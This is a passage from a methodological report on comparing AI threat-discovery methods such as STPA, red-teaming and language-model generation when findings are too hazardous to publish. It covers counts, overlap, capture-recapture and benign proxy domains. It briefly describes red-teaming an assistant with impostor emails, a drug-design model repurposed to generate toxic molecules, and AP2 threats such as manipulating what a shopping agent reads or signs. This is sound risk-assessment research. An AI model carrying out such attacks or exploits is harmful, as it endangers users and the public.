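# Comparing AI threat-discovery methods when their findings are too dangerous to publish

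## What threat-discovery methods produce and why publishing it can do harm

A threat-discovery method is a repeatable procedure, carried out by people, software or both, for finding ways an AI system could lead to serious harm. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have used such procedures for decades, and AI developers and outside researchers are now adapting them. Lawmakers have begun to ask for the results. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks that assess catastrophic risk (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

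The obvious way to choose between two threat-discovery methods is to run both on the same system, compare what they find, and publish the results. In biology or cyber offence, publishing the findings may help an attacker.

A harm pathway is a causal chain from an AI system's capability or behaviour to a specific harm, and a finding is one harm pathway that a method reports. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, "scenario building", which lays out the steps between a source of risk and the damage it does. The paper uses "threat modelling" only for cases where an adversary usually intends the damage. In this report, "threat" also includes accidents.

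### The main kinds of method

A harmless example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a public library runs an AI assistant that answers members' emails, renews loans and issues fines.

Structured hazard analysis starts with a loss to avoid and works out on paper how the system could cause it. In a fault tree, the analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, such as a library fining a member who returned a book on time, and maps the failures that could cause it underneath. Suppose the fine happens only if the return scanner misses the book and a later shelf check misses it too. The analyst joins these two failures with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. If the scanner misses one book in 100 and the shelf check fails one time in 20, one in 2,000 on-time returns leads to a wrongful fine.

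Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. It treats the system as a hierarchy of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be unsafe. In the library, the head librarian can suspend the assistant's power to issue fines but reads complaints only on Fridays. A mistake that begins on Monday therefore continues for four days, even though the librarian keeps to the timetable and the suspension software works. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees partly because a search for broken parts can miss hazards that arise between working ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for caution, which is that an AI system can generate failure paths that nobody drew in the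 diagram.

In expert elicitation, an organiser asks people who know the field. The organiser might ask eight librarians, separately, how the assistant could harm a member within a year and how likely each mishap is, then show them one another's reasons and let them revise their answers. Touzet and colleagues want organisers to calibrate the experts and report their uncertainty. They treat elicitation mainly as a source of probabilities, but the same interviews can also supply pathways to harm.

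Red-teaming means attacking the working system to see what it does. A tester might write to the assistant as a member's husband and ask for her borrowing history. In automated red-teaming, one program writes thousands of variants of that email and another flags any reply that gives away a record. The reply itself is proof of the failure, but testers find only the failures they manage to provoke. Wisakanto and colleagues list red-teaming among current assessment methods and consider the risks that testers fail to elicit a particular weakness of all these methods.

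The method that takes the least effort is to describe the library to a language model and ask for a hundred ways the assistant could do harm. People then remove the duplicates and the impossible items, and the list's usefulness depends heavily on how well they do this. Different kinds of methods can also be combined. For example, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate candidate loss scenarios as part of a structured analysis.

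### What a finding looks like

Suppose the person posing as the husband gets the borrowing history. The table below lists the parts that the red team's report might have. The last column shows how an attacker could use the same part if the report were about a pathogen or a hospital network.

| Part of the finding | In the library | Use to an attacker in a hazardous field |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or behaviour | The assistant accepts a claimed family tie as proof of identity | Which system to use, and for what |
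| Steps | The stranger writes; the assistant looks up the record; the assistant sends it | A plan in working order |
| Harm | A stranger learns what a member reads | An outcome worth aiming at |
| Evidence | The email and the reply | A tested example |
| Severity and likelihood | Minor harm, easy to repeat | A ranking of the options |
| Missing safeguard | Nobody asks the member for consent | The gap in the defences |

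Many findings carry little of this danger. Carlucci and colleagues reported that the published safety frameworks they studied name someone with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Regulators can use this finding, which is of almost no use to an attacker. The difficulty is with findings that describe pathways a hostile reader could follow.

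### Information hazards and attention hazards

This problem is usually called an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these risks partly by the form the information takes. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without details, because a capable reader can work them out. Merely showing that something is possible can be enough to prompt others to pursue it.

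An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent way to do harm, even one already in print. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and would have to search long for the best ones, so pointing out the promising ones saves him much of the work. A threat-discovery method does this kind of search, and its list of findings would show an adversary where to look.

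*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan took it as a sign that they thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. Al-Qaeda later started a bioterror programme after American officials voiced concern about bioterrorism. Neither the protocol nor the officials' statements explained how to make a weapon. Deleting the technical detail from a finding may therefore not make it safe, because the topic alone can do some of the damage.

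How much harm publication does depends on who reads it. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered information can circulate widely if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they probably have it already or soon will. But if there are many unskilled adversaries, most of them might never have made even an easy discovery themselves.

Secrecy can also make errors harder to correct, which matters when comparing methods. The same article gives an example. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal allowed them to keep its genetic sequence out of public databases, which also limited the number of groups able to work on a remedy. Most of the people who might have corrected the report lacked the means to check it. Other laboratories later received the strain, and their tests contradicted the claims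 about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

### A dangerous search reported without its outputs

The best-known case of a hazardous search by AI comes from chemistry. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited a small drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how AI for drug design could be misused. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues at the company took software that proposes new medicines and changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that a model predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. The team synthesised none of the molecules, so it did not test these predictions.

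The article that followed in 2022 gave the running time, the number of molecules and a general account of the approach. It listed none of the new molecules and withheld details of the method, though the reviewers could see those details. According to Ekins's later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the authors censored themselves, the Spiez Laboratory read and approved the text, and then the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Publication took five months.

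The article alerted many people, but it is much weaker as evidence about a method. Ekins reports that the White House, American defence agencies and the FBI got in touch, and he still asks whether the work should have been done at all. An ordinary reader could learn that the search was quick and that it rediscovered known agents, which is a real if modest test, but could not tell how many of the new molecules would prove toxic or whether a rival program would have done better. Urbina and his colleagues set out to give a warning and ran no rival program, so this is not a criticism of them, but a team comparing two such programs would have had to disclose much more.

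### Why a comparison needs what secrecy removes

Researchers who compare methods ordinarily publish their inputs, procedure, findings and the judgements behind their scores. A sceptic can then rerun the comparison, throw out a finding that looks wrong, or rescore the rest to see whether the ranking survives. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that openness about tests of biological capability helps researchers replicate studies and assess rival methodologies, but warns that it may also create information and attention hazards. It proposes sharing methods in depth only within trusted networks and publishing just an outline, which is seldom enough to rerun a test.

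Better methods make the conflict worse, because the strongest evidence that a method works is often the most dangerous to publish. Bostrom observed that the more closely defenders home in on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. For Lewis and colleagues, highly hazardous information adds significantly to the harm people could already do with what is widely available. Where an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, they consider the hardest piece to discover the worst one to release. Someone judging threat-discovery methods would give the highest marks for much the same findings, namely serious pathways that work and that nobody else had found. Researchers whose method finds only well-known threats can publish everything.

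Better methods tend to produce more dangerous findings, but there are exceptions. A method may outperform its rival by raising fewer false alarms, or by finding accidents and unclear responsibilities, and researchers can publish these results. Developers can often patch a computer security flaw, and describing it then does less harm, but a weakness in the human immune system cannot be fixed as quickly.

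Withholding the findings may not be enough, because other people can reproduce them from a sufficiently detailed procedure. Urbina's team could have deleted its 40,000 molecules, but anyone with the full method could have generated another 40,000 the same day. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, would let some high-risk projects go ahead on condition that they limit what they publish about methods as well as data. The danger depends on the kind of method. A stranger can rerun a language-model prompt in minutes, but would find it hard to reassemble a panel of virologists from a description of its meetings. Even a published ranking of methods for finding biological threats, with no findings attached, would show an attacker which method to try.

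### What a reader of a restricted comparison needs to know

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no controlled comparison of threat-discovery methods on hazardous content, but one may exist in journals, news reports or classified work, which the search did not cover. In the closest study it found, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to one generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The system was an invented composite, and the findings were safe to publish.

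STPA showed how delays in monitoring can make a sound intervention come too late. A related method, applied to published safety frameworks to find gaps, produced about 50 items, including duties with no named owner. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which tracks small variations in everyday work, showed how safeguards can gradually lose their calibration and independence. The team chose the three methods to complement one another and did not compare them under controlled conditions or rank them.

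Had it done so in a field where the findings must stay secret, a reader would have needed assurance on four points.

A fair comparison gives each method the same description of the system, the same scope, and comparable time, money, expertise and computing power. It also needs several analysts per method. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts who apply these methods to the same sources would plausibly identify different sets of hazards, so with only one analyst per method, differences in the results may partly reflect the analysts.

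The reader also needs to know that the findings were real. A language model can produce many pathways that fail at an early step, so a secret list of 200 will look better than a secret list of 40 unless someone checks them. As the botulinum episode showed, specialists can also report an alarming result in good faith that later tests contradict.

The comparison also depends on judges, who decide whether two findings are the same, whether a pathway is plausible, and how much weight to give one severe threat relative to several mild ones. Each decision can change which method ranks first. Readers who cannot repeat those decisions will want to know who the judges were, what rules they followed, whether they knew which method had produced each finding, and whether they stood to gain from the result.

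Finally, the reader needs to know that nobody left out unfavourable results. A developer promoting a method could run five comparisons, lose four and report only the fifth without writing anything false. In open research, a missing trial sometimes leaves traces, such as a public registration or a colleague who remembers it. If the work is confidential from the start, outsiders may never learn about the other four comparisons.

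## Measuring methods by counts, overlap and estimated coverage

The simplest way to compare two methods without showing their findings is to publish numbers calculated from those findings. Suppose a custodian holds two secret lists, produced by different methods from the same AI system. Method A produced 30 candidate findings, of which specialists judged 24 valid and 6 false. Method B produced 20, of which they judged 18 valid and 2 false. The overlap is the nine valid findings that appear on both lists. The custodian can publish every figure below without describing a harm pathway, although even counts can reveal a little about the findings.

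| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 24 | 18 |
| False findings | 6 of 30 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Valid findings the other method missed | 15 | 9 |
| Severity-weighted total | 40 | 50 |
| Hours of work per valid finding | 5 | 4 |

Method A produced more valid findings and more findings that the other method missed, while method B did better on every other measure. A developer who can run only one method might choose B for its higher total severity. A developer who already uses B would care more about the 15 findings that only A found.

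The severity-weighted total in the table counts a mild finding as 1 and a serious one as 5. Method A has 20 mild findings and 4 serious ones, while B has 10 mild and 8 serious. B therefore ranks first only if a serious finding counts as more than two and a half mild ones. The custodian can let readers choose their own weights by publishing the number of findings in each severity band.

People still have to assign the bands, and *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently specialists do this. It used threats to AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay for goods. After one rater had scored the threats, eight other specialists filled in the same scoring sheet for a sample of 25, and the researchers calculated bands from their answers. These matched the first rater's bands in 111 of 120 ratings. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, but its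 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement may be a good deal weaker. The sheet covered 21 separate factors, and judges who simply called a threat "serious" or "mild" might agree less often.

The cost figure should include the time spent on checking. A language model can produce 500 candidates for a few dollars, but if only 25 are valid and a specialist needs an hour to check each candidate, each valid finding requires an average of 20 hours of checking.

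### Deciding what is valid and what is the same

Specialists judge whether a candidate is valid by following its causal chain and looking for a step that would fail. For the library assistant, a tester can check this by sending the email. In a hazardous field, the test may be impossible to run safely. For example, a count of the "valid" molecules among the 40,000 in the chemistry case would have been a count of predictions. A custodian should therefore report separate counts of the findings that specialists confirmed by a test and those they only considered plausible.

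This kind of cleaning can remove much of a list. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), seven specialists and eight non-specialists wrote 2,991 questions that someone planning a biological attack might put to an AI model. The researchers removed questions that made no sense or were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside those about terrorism in general. They kept 1,361, less than half. A list of harm pathways could shrink in the same way, and two teams with different cleaning rules could report very different counts from the same raw list.

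After removing the false candidates, specialists merge duplicates within each list and then match findings across the two lists. Both steps depend on how much two findings must have in common to count as the same. Suppose red-teamers get the library assistant to reveal a member's borrowing history to five impostors posing as her husband, her daughter, her employer, a police officer and a library volunteer. A structured analysis of the same assistant yields three findings: a man posing as the husband can obtain the history, a missed scan followed by a missed shelf check leads to a wrongful fine, and wrongful fines continue for days because the head librarian reads complaints only on Fridays.

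| Two findings count as the same if they share | Red-teaming | Structured analysis | Overlap | Both lists combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact steps | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| The missing safeguard | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The harm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Under the second rule, the five impostors count as two findings, because the assistant lacks two checks, one on family ties and one on official roles. Red-teaming comes out ahead under the first rule but behind under the other two. The choice of rule also changes the time per finding. If red-teaming took ten hours, each finding took two hours under the first rule and ten under the third.

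The best rule depends on the reader's purpose. An engineer repairing the assistant would count missing safeguards, since one repair deals with every impostor who relies on the same gap. Whoever does the matching should choose the rule before seeing the lists, because afterwards they could pick a rule that makes a particular method win.

Some researchers define duplicates very broadly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes software that writes exam questions for AI models and tries to avoid repeats. The software treats two questions as duplicates if they test the same concept or require the same solution method, even when the wording, numbers and scenario differ. A similar rule would probably count all five impostors as one finding.

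Researchers may use software to match findings when the lists are long, and the choice of software can matter as much as the matching rule. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, the analysis of unsafe commands and feedback. The tool can have several models analyse the same system and measure how far they agree. Its first version matched items by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names.

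The researchers replaced it with a matcher that compares words. It ignores common words such as "the", divides the number of words two items share by the number of distinct words across the two, and accepts the best matches above 0.4. "The assistant sends the borrowing record to a stranger" and "The chatbot discloses loan history to an impostor" would score zero, although they describe the same failure. "The assistant fines a member who returned the book" and "The assistant refunds a member who returned the book" would score 0.67 and count as a match. When Tetteh and colleagues instead compared meanings, using a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, the match rate for most kinds of item rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. They call this rate an upper bound. No safety engineers matched the items by hand, so nobody knows which rate is more accurate.

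A generated threat's similarity to one identified by experts is weak evidence that it is valid. Grofsky (2025) compared 243 threats that experts had identified in 15 published case studies with more than 8,000 that AegisShield, a threat-modelling tool based on a language model, had generated for the same cases. The tool's threats were similar in meaning to the experts' threats to a statistically significant degree. However, the tool generated more than 30 threats for every one in the case studies, so some will resemble an expert's threat even if most are useless.

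### Coding findings to a fixed schema

Specialists can agree beforehand on a set of categories, called a schema, and assign each finding to one, instead of comparing every finding on one list with every finding on the other. Two findings count as the same if they fall into the same category. Each team can categorize its own findings and share only the categories, so neither has to see the other's findings.

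The biothreat benchmark papers, published in December 2025, show how such a schema can be partly public. With help from ten biosecurity experts, Ackerman and colleagues divided the development and use of a bacterial weapon into 9 categories and 27 narrower elements, under which they listed 117 tasks. They published the categories and elements because they considered them no more specific than the existing literature. They restricted the task list to vetted users because the tasks, listed in order, might serve as a blueprint. A custodian with a similar schema could code findings by task in secret and publish the results by category or element.

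The codes would also show how widely each method had searched. Suppose method A's 24 findings fall into 8 of the 27 elements, while B's 18 fall into 14. The totals alone would not show that B had searched more widely. Ackerman and colleagues use an imagined test of 100 questions, in ten groups of ten, to make a similar point about AI models. One model answers four questions in every group, and another answers all ten in half the groups and none in the rest. The second scores higher, but which model is more dangerous depends on what each group measures.

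When the text of a record is withheld, readers can still recalculate statistics from its codes, but they cannot check whether its labels are right. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much sensitive biomedical detail AI models reveal, gives each record a fixed code for its domain, scenario and other features. Where the text is too sensitive to release, the developers redact it and keep the code and the labels.

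A schema works badly for findings that its designers did not foresee. When Grofsky tried to assign threats to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of computer attackers' techniques, 85.4% of the assignments succeeded. The remaining threats may have been too vague to place, or real but missing from the catalogue. Real threats that fit no category could be the most valuable findings in a comparison of methods, and a coder who discards them or forces them into the nearest category penalises the more original method. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may find pathways nobody has considered, and that, as far as they know, no developer of biological-threat benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. A custodian should at least publish the number of valid findings that fit no category.

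### Estimating what both methods missed

A method's coverage is the share of all real harm pathways in the agreed scope that it finds. None of these counts measures coverage, because nobody knows how many pathways there are. A technique called capture-recapture can estimate the total from the overlap between two lists.

A biologist who wants to know how many fish live in a pond catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half of her next catch is marked, she concludes that she marked about half the fish in the pond. In the example at the start of this section, 9 of method B's 18 findings were already on method A's list. If B's list is a fair sample of all the pathways, A's 24 findings are about half of them, so there are about 48 in total.

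The algebra shows what the estimate relies on. Let N be the unknown total, and suppose A finds any given pathway with probability a and B finds it with probability b. On average A finds Na pathways and B finds Nb. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, they share Nab. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap leaves N:

N = (24 × 18) / 9 = 48

This formula tends to run high when the numbers are small. The usual remedy, Chapman's correction, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

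N = (25 × 19) / 10 − 1 = 46.5

Together the two methods found 24 + 18 − 9 = 33 different pathways, so by the first formula about 15 remain undiscovered. The uncertainty is large. The standard formula for the error puts the upper end of a 95% range for the total number of pathways at about 61, and the total cannot be lower than the 33 already found.

Now suppose both methods use the same language model. They tend to find and miss the same pathways, so the overlap rises to 14. The estimated total falls to 24 × 18 / 14, or about 31, although the actual number of pathways has not changed. Together the two methods find only 28 pathways instead of 33, yet their estimated coverage rises from 69% to 91%. A developer who relied on this figure would wrongly think the search was nearly finished.

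Other failures can push the estimate in either direction:

| What happens | A | B | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 24 | 18 | 9 | 48 |
| Both methods use the same language model | 24 | 18 | 14 | 31 |
| Each method looks for a different kind of threat | 24 | 18 | 3 | 144 |
| Judges overlook three matches | 24 | 18 | 6 | 72 |
| Six of A's unshared findings prove false and judges remove them | 18 | 18 | 9 | 36 |

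The third row applies to teams like Carlucci and colleagues, who chose methods to complement one another. This is a sensible way to find more hazards, but it makes the overlap useless for estimating how many remain. The estimate also depends on the judges' matching rule. In the library example, the formula gives a total of 15, 6 or 2 under different rules, although those lists are far too short for a real estimate.

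The formula can also fail when the methods are independent, because some pathways are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 pathways, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are obscure. Each method has a 90% chance of finding each obvious pathway and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each method finds 26 pathways and the two share 17, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 40, less than half the true number. The obscure pathways would include dangerous ones that take rare expertise to see, and the estimate is least reliable for these.

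Software engineers have long used capture-recapture in inspections. Several reviewers read the same design document separately, and the overlap between the defects they report helps a manager decide whether to order another review. Some defects are much harder to spot than others, so engineers often use versions of the estimator that allow for this, which need more than two reviewers.

Researchers use a related estimate in fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They borrow it from ecology, treating each behaviour of the program as a species. The chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs tried. After 10,000 inputs with 20 behaviours seen once, that chance is about 0.2%. The same calculation would work for a language-model prompt that a team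 can run thousands of times. A low result would show that more runs of that prompt would find little new, but a different method might still find plenty.

Capture-recapture can suggest how much searching remains, but it does not help choose between two methods. In the original example, method A's estimated coverage is 24/48 and method B's is 18/48. Because the denominator is the same, the method with more valid findings always has the higher estimated coverage, whatever the overlap.

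### An open comparison of two threat lists

A study of the AP2 payments protocol, published in August 2026, shows how much judgement a single coverage figure requires. When a person approves a purchase, AP2 records the approval in a signed digital document. Aviv and colleagues looked for ways to make a shopping agent pay for something its user did not want. Using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI system into seven layers, they listed 48 threats. To see whether a different method would find the same threats, they ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to look for six standard types of security threat.

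STRIDE-GPT, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3, analyzed each of five protocol setups once. Its input described the protocol but left out the names of the 48 threats, the terms of the MAESTRO framework and the number of threats to expect. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios.

A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, then compared each of the 48 threats with all 124 scenarios. It labelled a threat fully covered if one or more scenarios included the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and the relevant conditions. It labelled a threat partly covered if the scenarios included the central failure and its effect but omitted or were vague about some detail specific to AP2. The researchers checked every full or partial match by hand and changed one from full to partial.

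| Type of threat | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent reads or signs | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Faking someone's authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Corrupting software or trusted sources | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or altering a transaction's records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

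STRIDE-GPT therefore covered 32 of the 48 threats fully or partly, or 67%. If partial matches do not count, the figure is 40%.

Aviv and colleagues also asked two outside security specialists to examine the 16 threats that STRIDE-GPT had apparently missed. The specialists judged whether each was a real threat to AP2 and whether it repeated one that STRIDE-GPT had found. They agreed on 15 of the 16, and after discussing the last one they classed all 16 as real and distinct. This rules out the possibility that STRIDE-GPT looked worse because near-duplicates were counted as separate misses.

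However, the outside specialists judged the 16 threats, not the model's decision that no scenario matched them, and the researchers' own check also left out these negative decisions. If GPT-5.5 missed some matches, STRIDE-GPT's true result is higher than 67%. The result may instead be too high, because both methods worked from the same description of the protocol, which the researchers note may have increased agreement. They also ran the tool only once per setup, so the variation between runs is unknown.

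The study could have shown STRIDE-GPT to be the better method only if STRIDE-GPT had found threats missing from the list of 48. The researchers looked for such threats and reported that all 124 scenarios matched at least one item on the list. But a scenario could match an item and still contain something new, so the matches don't prove that the list was complete. A capture-recapture estimate would have the same flaw. Because every scenario matched the list, the formula would put the total at exactly 48, as if no threats were missing.

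Readers can raise these objections because Aviv and colleagues published their threats, matching rules and results for each type of threat. The team could publish these partly because they had found no complete public deployment of AP2. They also proposed fixes for the eight most serious threats. A custodian reporting a secret comparison might publish only "32 out of 48". Readers would then not know how many matches were partial, or that nobody had checked the negative decisions.

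### When the language model changes the count

A difference between two methods may come from the language models they use. In a July 2026 study, Tetteh and colleagues held the method constant and changed only the model. They used their STPA tool to analyse a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. They tested 2024 and 2025 models from five companies, with the same instructions and settings for each. The researchers counted the unsafe control actions each model reported, meaning commands that would be dangerous to give, withhold or mistime. They also used keyword searches to see how many of 21 standard themes appeared in the text.

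| Model | Unsafe control actions per system | Themes found, out of 21 | Themes per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 182.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101.3 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 reported four times as many unsafe control actions as GPT-4o but only 2.2 times as many themes. Repeating the analysis with four of the models usually changed the counts by no more than 12%, so chance does not explain a gap this large.

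The tool's design explains some of the difference in counts between models. The model first lists the system's controllers and their commands, and the tool then asks about four possible errors for every command. A model that lists "send a reminder" and "send a second reminder" as separate commands gets eight questions, while a model that combines them gets four. The longer list that results may show only that the model divided the system more finely, not that it understood the system better.

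Coverage can also rise because a model writes more. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse itself, starting from short, medium and long descriptions of the same components. They searched the output for eight themes about running such tools safely, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. The output with 48 unsafe control actions contained three of the themes, the one with 60 contained four, and the one with 80 contained all eight. The longest output came from the longest description, which also gave the model more details to repeat. The evidence is weak because each description was analysed only once, but the researchers conclude that the coverage score partly reflects the volume of text. A method that produces long reports may therefore score better under keyword matching without finding more.

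The number of themes found also depended on whether a keyword search or GPT-4o did the scoring. In one set of analyses, the keyword search found 13 of the 21 themes and GPT-4o found all 21. In another set, the keyword search found 12 and GPT-4o found 5. No human experts scored the same texts, so neither method can be checked against a reliable standard.

Giving both methods the same language model makes a comparison fairer, because a better model can't then be mistaken for a better method. But it also gives both methods the same blind spots, which raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. When four models analysed the STPA tool, Claude Sonnet 4 found 17 of the 21 themes, and the other three, from OpenAI and Google, found nothing that it had missed. GPT-4o found nine, all of them among the 17. Capture-recapture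 estimates a total of 17 themes from the Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o findings, but a different pair of models found 18 in the same system.

Researchers could separate the two problems by running each method several times with each of several models. They would compare the methods only on runs that used the same model, then check whether the ranking holds with the other models. With two methods, three models and three runs of each combination, specialists would have 18 secret lists to check and match.

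## Testing methods in benign domains that resemble hazardous ones

Specialists could check and match those 18 lists in public if the threats on them were harmless. Researchers can instead run both methods on a benign proxy, a harmless domain or task that requires reasoning similar to that of a hazardous one, and publish everything so that anyone can recheck the ranking. Because the results come from a different domain, the researchers also need evidence that the ranking would hold in the hazardous domain.

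### Building a proxy

Suppose a team wants to compare methods for finding ways an AI system could help a novice produce a dangerous microbe. The team first lists the kinds of reasoning an attacker would need. The attacker would have to plan over several stages, pick up practical skills that written instructions leave out (tacit knowledge), work out why an attempt failed, and get past a check meant to stop them. A general list is enough, and the public part of Ackerman and colleagues' schema would be a reasonable starting point.

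The team then looks for a harmless domain with the same demands. Counterfeiting a protected regional cheese might be suitable. The team would use each method to find ways an AI assistant could help a novice forger, and publishing the findings would, at worst, lead to some counterfeit cheese.

In cyber offence, a team might worry about an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network. The team could instead build a network for an imaginary theatre, on machines with no outside connection, and write its booking software for the test. Each method would look for ways an agent could get from the public booking page to the payroll. Nobody else would run this software, so an attacker could do little with a flaw in it.

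| Demand | Counterfeit cheese | Imaginary theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Planning over several stages | Obtain the culture, make the cheese, age it for months, sell it | Get from the booking page to a staff account, and from there to the payroll |
| Tacit knowledge | Judge by touch when the curd is ready | Guess from experience how a small organisation sets up its accounts |
| Troubleshooting | Work out why a batch turned bitter | Work out why yesterday's login no longer works |
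| Evading a check | Pass the inspector's tasting and laboratory test | Avoid the alarm for unusual logins |

Specialists in the hazardous domain then check that the proxy matches it. The team might ask five microbiologists to rate independently how heavily each domain relies on each kind of reasoning, and change the proxy where the two domains' ratings differ. The specialists should also look for skills that only the proxy requires. If half the cheese pathways depend on trademark law, a method that is good with legal documents will score well for an irrelevant reason.

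Some methods are hard to test in a proxy domain because they depend on knowledge of the hazardous one. If the proxy for virology were cheesemaking, for example, the team would have to replace a panel of virologists with cheesemakers. The test would then measure how well the organiser runs a panel, but not what the virologists know.

### Rank agreement

The proxy needs rank agreement with the hazardous domain, which is the degree to which two tests put the same methods in the same order. It doesn't have to produce the same scores. Suppose method A finds 30 valid cheese pathways and method B finds 20, while on pathogens they would find 12 and 7. The proxy has still picked the better method.

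A correlation, r, between the two sets of scores can be turned into a probability of picking the right method. Assume that the scores are jointly normal, which roughly means that each set follows a bell curve and that the two are related by a straight line with some scatter. Take two methods at random. The method ahead on the proxy is also ahead in the real domain with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

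where the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation r | Chance that the proxy picks the better method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy picks the wrong method about one time in seven.

Let x be the gap between the two methods on the proxy and y the gap in the real domain, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If r is the correlation between them, then y = rx + √(1 − r²)e, where e is independent noise with the same normal distribution as x. On a plot of x against e, the possible results form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction from the centre. The lines x = 0 and y = 0 cross at the centre and divide the cloud into four wedges. The proxy gives the right ranking in the two opposite wedges where x and y have the same sign. Together these cover 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the circle, which is therefore the probability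 that the proxy ranks the methods correctly.

These percentages are averages over small and large leads. With r = 0.6, a method that leads on the proxy by half a standard deviation of the methods' scores has about a 60% chance of being better in the real domain. With a lead of two standard deviations, the chance is about 86%. Researchers should therefore publish the size of each lead as well as the ranking.

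### Estimating the correlation with a small secret test

A custodian could estimate r, rather than rely on expert ratings that give no value for it, by running several methods on both the proxy and the real domain, keeping the hazardous findings secret, and publishing only the correlation. This secret test also ranks the methods it includes, and the custodian could publish that ranking instead. The proxy becomes worthwhile when new methods keep arriving, because their developers can test them on it openly without a new secret test each time.

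The estimate will be rough because there are few methods to test. If the custodian tests six methods and gets a correlation of 0.6, the standard 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.95. The proxy might then pick the better of two methods 90% of the time, or less than half the time. With 30 methods, the interval would shrink to 0.31 to 0.79, which corresponds to picking the better method 60% to 79% of the time. The custodian could reach 30 by counting variants of the same method, such as one prompt run on ten language models, but variants tend to succeed and fail together, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated methods.

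Noise in the scores also makes a good proxy look worse than it is. If chance accounts for 30% of the variation in each set of scores, a true correlation of 0.9 will be measured as about 0.63. Repeating each method with different analysts reduces the noise, but in the hazardous domain every repeat produces another secret list for specialists to check.

The correlation between performance on the proxy and performance in the hazardous domain can also fall after the custodian has measured it. Once a proxy is public, developers can tune their methods to it, and a method that gets better at finding ways to counterfeit cheese may not get better at finding threats from pathogens. Researchers could switch to a new proxy every year, but each one would need its own secret test.

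### Whether benign tasks rank AI models correctly

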